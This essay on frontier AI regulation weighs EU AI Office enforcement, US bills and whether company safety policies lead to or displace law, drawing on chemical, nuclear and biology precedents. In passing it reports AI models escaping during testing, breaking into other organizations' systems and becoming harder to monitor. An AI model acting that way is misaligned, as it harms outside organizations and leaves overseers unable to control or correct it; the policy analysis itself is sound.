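Before August 2026, the AI Office could only help companies comply. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes a year of "technical compliance dialogues". It also notes that models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to meet the rules. The Office gained its formal powers in August 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff.

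The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received them. Companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office also launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers.

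On September 11, a Commission spokesman told journalists that in extreme cases the EU could restrict, withdraw "or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously raised this possibility in connection with particular incidents. In October, the Commission called a special meeting of its independent scientific panel to discuss loss of control and recursive self-improvement.

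OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the Office documents about their summer incidents. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). These are useful questions, and a company can't refuse to answer them the way it could refuse METR.

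On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By then it had held its powers for four months. A 90-day waiting period that began on the day it gained them would have ended in October.

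If the investigations open, the Commission will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research. Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers told reporters that the Act may not cover them. The Commission could argue that a company whose tests endanger outsiders has failed to assess its risks properly. The exemption also does not apply to testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as deliberate testing outside a laboratory, which does not fit an accidental escape well. The Commission would have an easier case if the model was already on sale when its developer tested it. If the companies won, European law would barely cover the testing stage, when the most serious incidents of 2026 took place.

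In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, several nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to move faster and use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked that the EU be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The EU would struggle to do that now, because it has 36 evaluators for all of the world's frontier developers.

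### Washington and the states

Congress has passed nothing comparable. On September 29, 2026, the day six company leaders signed the White House accord, one senator's objection blocked quick passage of a bill for mandatory safety reviews. The Senate can pass a bill quickly only if nobody objects. Supporters can still seek an ordinary vote, but they usually need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Any bill that has not passed by early January lapses with the outgoing Congress, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

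Some federal proposals would be much stricter than the state laws. Mills describes a bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on September 24, which would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Fines for a violation that lasted a year could reach about $91 million.

The Trump administration has put more effort into removing state laws. A December 2025 executive order told federal agencies to challenge those that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't repeal a state law, so the government would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, or persuade Congress to override it. Congress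 has been reluctant to do that. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

The administration's complaint about inconsistent rules has some merit in general, since 50 different laws would be expensive to follow. It is weaker for frontier safety, because New York copied most of California's text and a developer could probably write one framework for both states. SB 53 also allows California to let developers meet their incident-reporting duty by complying with a federal standard that is at least as strict. The complaint would be stronger if states began to set different limits on the pace of AI development, as California might with SB 27.

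Newsom presented SB 53 as a model for other states while there is no national framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Amodei's proposed federal law would leave states free to go further in most areas. If Congress instead overrode the state laws without replacing them, American companies could stop sending California their assessments of how dangerous their internal models are. They would still have to follow the EU's rules for models they sell in Europe.

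## Do rules lead to stronger limits or take their place?

AI laws in California, New York and the EU all drew on policies that companies had written for themselves, as supporters of responsible scaling policies (RSPs) had hoped in 2023. Yet none of these laws orders a pause. People who wanted one disagree about whether the company policies brought a pause closer or helped to prevent it.

One hypothesis is that voluntary rules lead to law. Companies find out which safeguards are feasible, officials get a text to copy, and companies that already pay to comply want their rivals to pay too. The other hypothesis is that voluntary rules take the place of law, because voters, campaigners and officials conclude that someone is already dealing with the problem and stop demanding more.

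A law that copies company policies is consistent with both hypotheses, because it could be a step toward a stricter law or the strictest one that legislators will now pass. The hypotheses differ more clearly in their other predictions.

| | If voluntary rules prepare the ground | If they displace law |
|---|---|---|
| Public support for a law after companies act | Rises or holds steady | Falls |
| What the law demands | More than companies already do | No more than companies already do |
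| When companies make promises | When they learn of a danger | When a strict law looks likely |
| What companies do once the threat of law fades | Keep their promises | Weaken them |

Voluntary rules can be worth having even if they make a law less likely. Suppose a law that would cut some risk by 80 percent has a 40 percent chance of passing, so the expected cut is 32 percent. Companies then make a promise that cuts the risk by 30 percent if no law passes. The promise does more good than harm unless it lowers the chance of the law to below 4 percent. But if the promise cuts the risk by only 5 percent, it does more harm than good if the chance of the law falls below 36 percent. The main worry is therefore weak promises and strong ones that companies later withdraw.

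### Experiments on public support

The best direct evidence of displacement comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. When companies adopted relatively modest voluntary environmental programs, all three groups became less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The activists' response is striking because they have the most reason to be suspicious of such programs.

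The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. This complicates the usual view that broad participation is a strength of a voluntary AI agreement. If the result carries over to AI, the White House accord, which six leading companies signed together, should reduce demand for a law more than Anthropic's first RSP did when no other company had one.

By contrast, *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) reports two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. In these studies, when a company announced that it was changing its practices, public support for a law requiring the change could increase, although the effect depended on people's politics. One explanation is that the announcement draws attention to a problem people had not thought needed a law.

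Both results can be right. A grocery chain that stops selling eggs from caged hens has done what the law would require, which shows that compliance is possible. A modest program does less than the law would, so it can look like a substitute. By this reasoning, a company that paused would make a pause law easier to pass, while one that published a policy about when it might pause could make it harder. But opinions in an experiment may not predict votes in a legislature, and neither set of experiments concerned AI.

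Rules of conduct can also displace stronger limits by delaying them. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* presents a mathematical model of companies, activists and regulators in which the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but delays action. A two-year delay might be tolerable for a slow-moving pollution problem, but it would be very dangerous for AI if Amodei is right that models could become capable of a catastrophe within a year.

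### A code without penalties

The American chemical industry is a test of whether a voluntary code changes what companies do. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the whole industry suffered, and the share of people who viewed it favorably fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989, the industry's main trade association launched a program called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. The program had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and graded their own progress, with no requirement for outside checks.

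King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members across 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They used the US government's public inventory of toxic releases, weighted chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size in the same branch of the industry.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After they joined, they cleaned up no faster than non-members, and in some comparisons they were slower. King and Lenox found no sign that the program had helped, but they were cautious about claiming that membership made things worse, because the evidence for that disappeared when they controlled for fixed differences between companies.

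Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. A member could therefore have credited Responsible Care for a large drop in its own emissions, even though companies outside the program were improving at least as quickly. The same problem arises when an AI company credits its safety policy for safeguards it might have built anyway.

King and Lenox suggested that membership might have drawn outside attention to non-members, which would explain why only non-members sped up after 1990. If so, the code partly protected the companies that had signed it from that attention.

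This evidence has an important weakness, because companies choose whether to join. If the companies that join are those that find pollution hardest to cut, the program will look worse than it is. In a later study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, Dow Chemical might join because of political pressure on a plant in New Jersey, and that pressure would not directly change how much its plant in Louisiana polluted.

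With this correction, they found no reduction in pollution at members' plants. Their data covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution, adjusted for plant size, was 7 to 9 percent higher than at comparable plants outside the program. The average plant was improving by 6 percent a year, so joining would have set a plant back by about a year.

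Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also describe work by the researcher Givel, who used the association's once-confidential documents to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to keep regulation away. The trade journalist Nick Basta thought that even if the program began as a defensive move, its later addition of compulsory compliance and audits was remarkable. But companies had no outside certification under the program until at least 2002, so even on this more favorable account, they took more than 12 years to accept a check on their own claims.

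Many frontier safety frameworks have the same weaknesses as Responsible Care, because companies choose their own limits and judge whether they have met them. Researchers could at least test Responsible Care, because the law made every large chemical plant report its emissions. No law makes AI developers publish comparable figures, such as how often their agents enter outside systems without permission.

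### Why nuclear inspectors had more influence

American nuclear companies also set up a private body after a disaster, with much better results. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that the industry formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year, on the recommendation of a panel President Carter had appointed. INPO sends teams of experts, many on loan from other power companies, to inspect each plant.

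INPO's inspections can be tougher than the government's. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), said INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho (2026), in *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*). INPO cannot close a plant, but James Ellis, its former head, said it holds companies to account in several other ways. It gives each plant a numerical grade, other companies press those that lag behind to improve, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. INPO keeps its findings confidential, which makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes.

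The companies also had unusually strong reasons to care about one another's plants. Reddy explains in an essay on insurance and AI that, under the Price-Anderson Act, every operator must pay toward the damage from a major accident at any one plant. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the commission investigating the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill noted that the nuclear industry also depended entirely on government permission to operate. Only 26 companies ran reactors, at 66 sites, and regulation limited how much they competed.

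INPO was backed by a government regulator, the NRC, that could close a plant. In December 1985, INPO found that performance at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was still getting worse. The problems continued for more than a year, until the NRC ordered both working reactors to shut down in March 1987, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. INPO's president then called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation."

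INPO is therefore good evidence that private rules can work alongside a strong law, but poor evidence that they can replace or lead to one, because the NRC was already licensing reactors before INPO existed.

There are even fewer frontier AI developers than nuclear operators, which should make peer inspection easier. But they compete hard, they don't have to pay for one another's accidents, and no American agency can order them to stop training. Newcomers may be another problem. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors, many of them startups, has joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. An AI startup could easily stay outside a new body that lacks INPO's reputation.

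### When biologists stopped

Biologists have twice combined a pause with rules, and the pause came first both times. In the early 1970s, researchers learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus could escape from a laboratory and infect people.

In July 1974, eleven leading scientists, including several who had developed the technique, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumors, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The scientists also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines and called for an international meeting. Nobody is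 known to have broken the moratorium.

About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, the California conference center that later hosted the meeting that produced the 2017 AI principles. They agreed that, after a seven-month pause, most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger. The most dangerous experiments would still have to wait.

NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one with filtered air. For riskier work, they also required weakened bacteria that would probably die if they escaped. They banned six kinds of experiment, including the deliberate release of modified organisms. A university that broke the rules could lose its NIH funding, but private companies did not have to follow them.

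Congress considered more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have covered everyone, and passed none of them. Many scientists had lobbied against the bills, arguing that the NIH guidelines were enough. The guidelines seem to have taken the place of a law, though the law may not have been needed. New experiments at the time suggested that the risks were smaller than people had feared, and by the early 1980s NIH had exempted most of the work or moved it to the lowest level of containment.

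### A funding pause that came back

The second case concerns gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a microbe new or stronger abilities, often to learn how it might evolve. In 2011, two teams revealed that they had altered a deadly bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to a voluntary 60-day pause, but it lasted a year.

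The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after a series of accidents with anthrax and other germs at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more easily spread through the air among mammals. It also asked researchers who already had funding to stop such experiments voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH later let 10 of them continue.

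The pause ended in December 2017, after more than three years, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review framework. Before funding an experiment likely to create an enhanced pandemic germ, officials would ask whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. The framework allowed the work to resume case by case. But the funding agency decided which proposals to send for review, and by 2021 the department had reviewed only three projects. Critics suspected that the agency was defining the danger too narrowly.

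After the Covid-19 pandemic and the dispute over its origin, the government wrote a broader policy, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to replace it and to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The earlier weak rule had not ruled out another pause, but it lasted more than seven years, and the pause returned only after a pandemic and a change of government.

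| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research |
|---|---|---|
| Who called the pause | Leading researchers in the field | US government |
| What stopped | Two kinds of experiment | New federal funding for certain work on three kinds of virus |
| How long it lasted | 7 months | 3 years and 2 months |
| Who could enforce the later rules | NIH, by withdrawing grants | Federal agencies, by refusing grants |
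| What the rules allowed | Nearly all the work, under containment | Approved projects, case by case |

Several conditions made these pauses possible. Few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on public money, so a government could stop them without passing a law. The organizers named particular experiments instead of halting a whole science. In 1974, hardly anyone had built a business on recombinant DNA, so a researcher who waited mainly lost time.

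Frontier AI is also concentrated in a few organizations, but they pay for their own research, so threatening to withhold grants would have little effect. A government would instead need legal power over training or control of the chips. AI companies also have customers and shareholders who expect the next model. Training one general model improves many abilities at once, so developers can't easily postpone only the dangerous ones.

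It also matters whether work stops before the rules are written. The biologists who paused experiments in 1974 needed rules before they could resume, so the people most impatient to work had a reason to help finish them. RSPs were meant to create similar pressure, but only after a test had triggered a halt. AI developers have kept training models while legislators argue over the rules, so a delay in writing a law does not hold up their work.

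### Laws that stop where company practice stops

Williams and Freund write that Anthropic's RSP and the frameworks other companies modeled on it were a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This supports the preparation hypothesis. In 2023, no legislature had required a frontier developer to publish a safety framework, and within three years such documents had legal force in the EU and California.

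Karnofsky made a similar claim in February 2026, when he explained Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). He wrote that a requirement to have something like an RSP was a large part of the most promising laws that had passed or come close. But he did not think anyone had come close to passing a law that required specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause in certain circumstances. In his experience, policymakers cared enormously about what companies could do without slowing down, so it was much easier to require what companies already did.

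A reader objected that the EU's code of practice already contains a conditional pause and asked how this differed from the regulation Karnofsky had wanted. The main difference is that the code lets signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, as companies did in the voluntary frameworks it drew on.

If laws mostly copy what companies do, a company that weakens its policy may also weaken the next law. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before any legislature had copied it. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. A company with two documents can put its ambitious goals in one and only what the law requires in the other, and regulators will enforce only the second.

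The timing of these promises fits the displacement hypothesis fairly well. Karnofsky recalled that companies introduced RSPs when aggressive regulation seemed roughly at its most likely. Anthropic removed its promise to pause after concluding that strong regulation was unlikely. But the timing also fits Karnofsky's explanation, that the policy had relied on regulation to bind rivals and made less sense without it. The timing therefore doesn't show that Anthropic ever meant to head off a law.

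### Supporters and critics look back

The rewrite led people who had argued about RSPs in 2023 to ask who had been right. One longtime critic recalled wanting safety advocates to tell policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast and to press for limits on the computing power companies could use in training. Instead, the critic wrote, most of the field's resources went into plans built on RSPs. Some people worked on tests to determine when a rule would apply, and others negotiated with companies and governments over what it would then require. The critic thought governments had turned out to be less interested in these conditional rules than in direct ones, which need no elaborate testing.

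Someone who had argued the other side replied that the critic's view of RSPs had "aged better than mine", but did not accept all of the critic's current conclusions. Another participant thought the critic had overstated how much of the field's effort went into RSPs, because a lot of work had also gone into reducing or understanding the risk of misaligned models. The critic defended the word "most", estimating that RSPs had taken about 60 percent of the field's talent and funding.

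Evan Hubinger, who had called RSPs "pauses done right", agreed that people should now have less faith in the original plan. He said he had always been clear that the plan depended heavily on turning company policies into regulation, and he considered that extremely unlikely by 2026. Anthropic was now relying on transparency instead.

Karnofsky conceded that some of the founding hopes for RSPs looked untenable, although he did not consider the matter completely settled. But he thought the "pause now" movement had fared even worse. Political support for slowing AI was much weaker than he had hoped, and he had seen roughly no interest in limiting the size of training runs. Governments had used computing thresholds only to decide who had to report. He saw little reason to think that governments would have accepted an immediate pause if they would not accept one that depended on proof of danger.

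The critic replied that political support in early 2026 was about as high as they had expected in 2023, or slightly higher. They argued that a short pause in those years would have been of little use in itself, but would have made later pauses more likely, when they would matter more. The critic would have chosen to halt at about the level of capability expected in early 2027.

Both sides were judging a pause campaign that nobody had fully attempted. If most of the money and talent went to RSPs, the failure to win a pause is weak evidence of what a better-funded campaign could have done. RSP supporters can answer that a campaign with so little political support might have achieved nothing, and would have left legislators without the frameworks they copied.

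Another reader questioned whether companies could only observe political will. The reader thought Amodei's dismissals of a general pause had helped make the idea seem absurd, and argued that support would grow if he said publicly that a pause was possible and desirable. Karnofsky expected that a company pausing alone to raise the alarm would look deluded and would mainly help its rivals raise money and hire staff.

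Events later in 2026 partly supported the reader's view. Amodei called for pacing that September, other company leaders also endorsed a slowdown, and legislators began to discuss limits they had ignored in the spring. California's SB 27 would cap research computing whether or not tests had shown a model to be dangerous, which is closer to what the critic had wanted in 2023 than to an RSP. But company leaders spoke up after their models had broken into other organizations' systems, so those incidents may have mattered more than the leaders' statements or the strategy of the past three years.

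### A minimum or a maximum

Congress could soon make rules take the place of stronger limits by law, rather than through public mood. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2, proposes a federal framework for the most capable models. The framework would write the contents of SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill, SB 315, into federal law and stop states from making their own rules (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). It would also strengthen the federal center that tests frontier models, so that officials could measure how much AI was speeding up its own development.

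States could then not go beyond rules that began as company policies. Depending on how Congress worded the ban, it could block SB 27. The federal government could still set stricter limits later, and better measurements might help justify them. But supporters would have to win in Congress instead of starting with one willing state.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a body modeled on FINRA, which the brokerage industry funds to police itself under a federal agency's supervision. Companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Federal supervision could give this body the kind of backing that INPO had and Responsible Care lacked. But a review before release would not restrict training or internal use unless the agency had broader powers.

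Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that a regulator set minimum standards, based partly on industry practice, that could never be lowered. The government could also step in during an emergency that the standards did not cover, subject to quick court review. If such a rule had been in force in 2025, and the regulator had adopted Anthropic's promise to pause as a standard, Anthropic could not have removed it in February 2026. But companies might be slower to adopt a practice if they knew a regulator could make it permanent.
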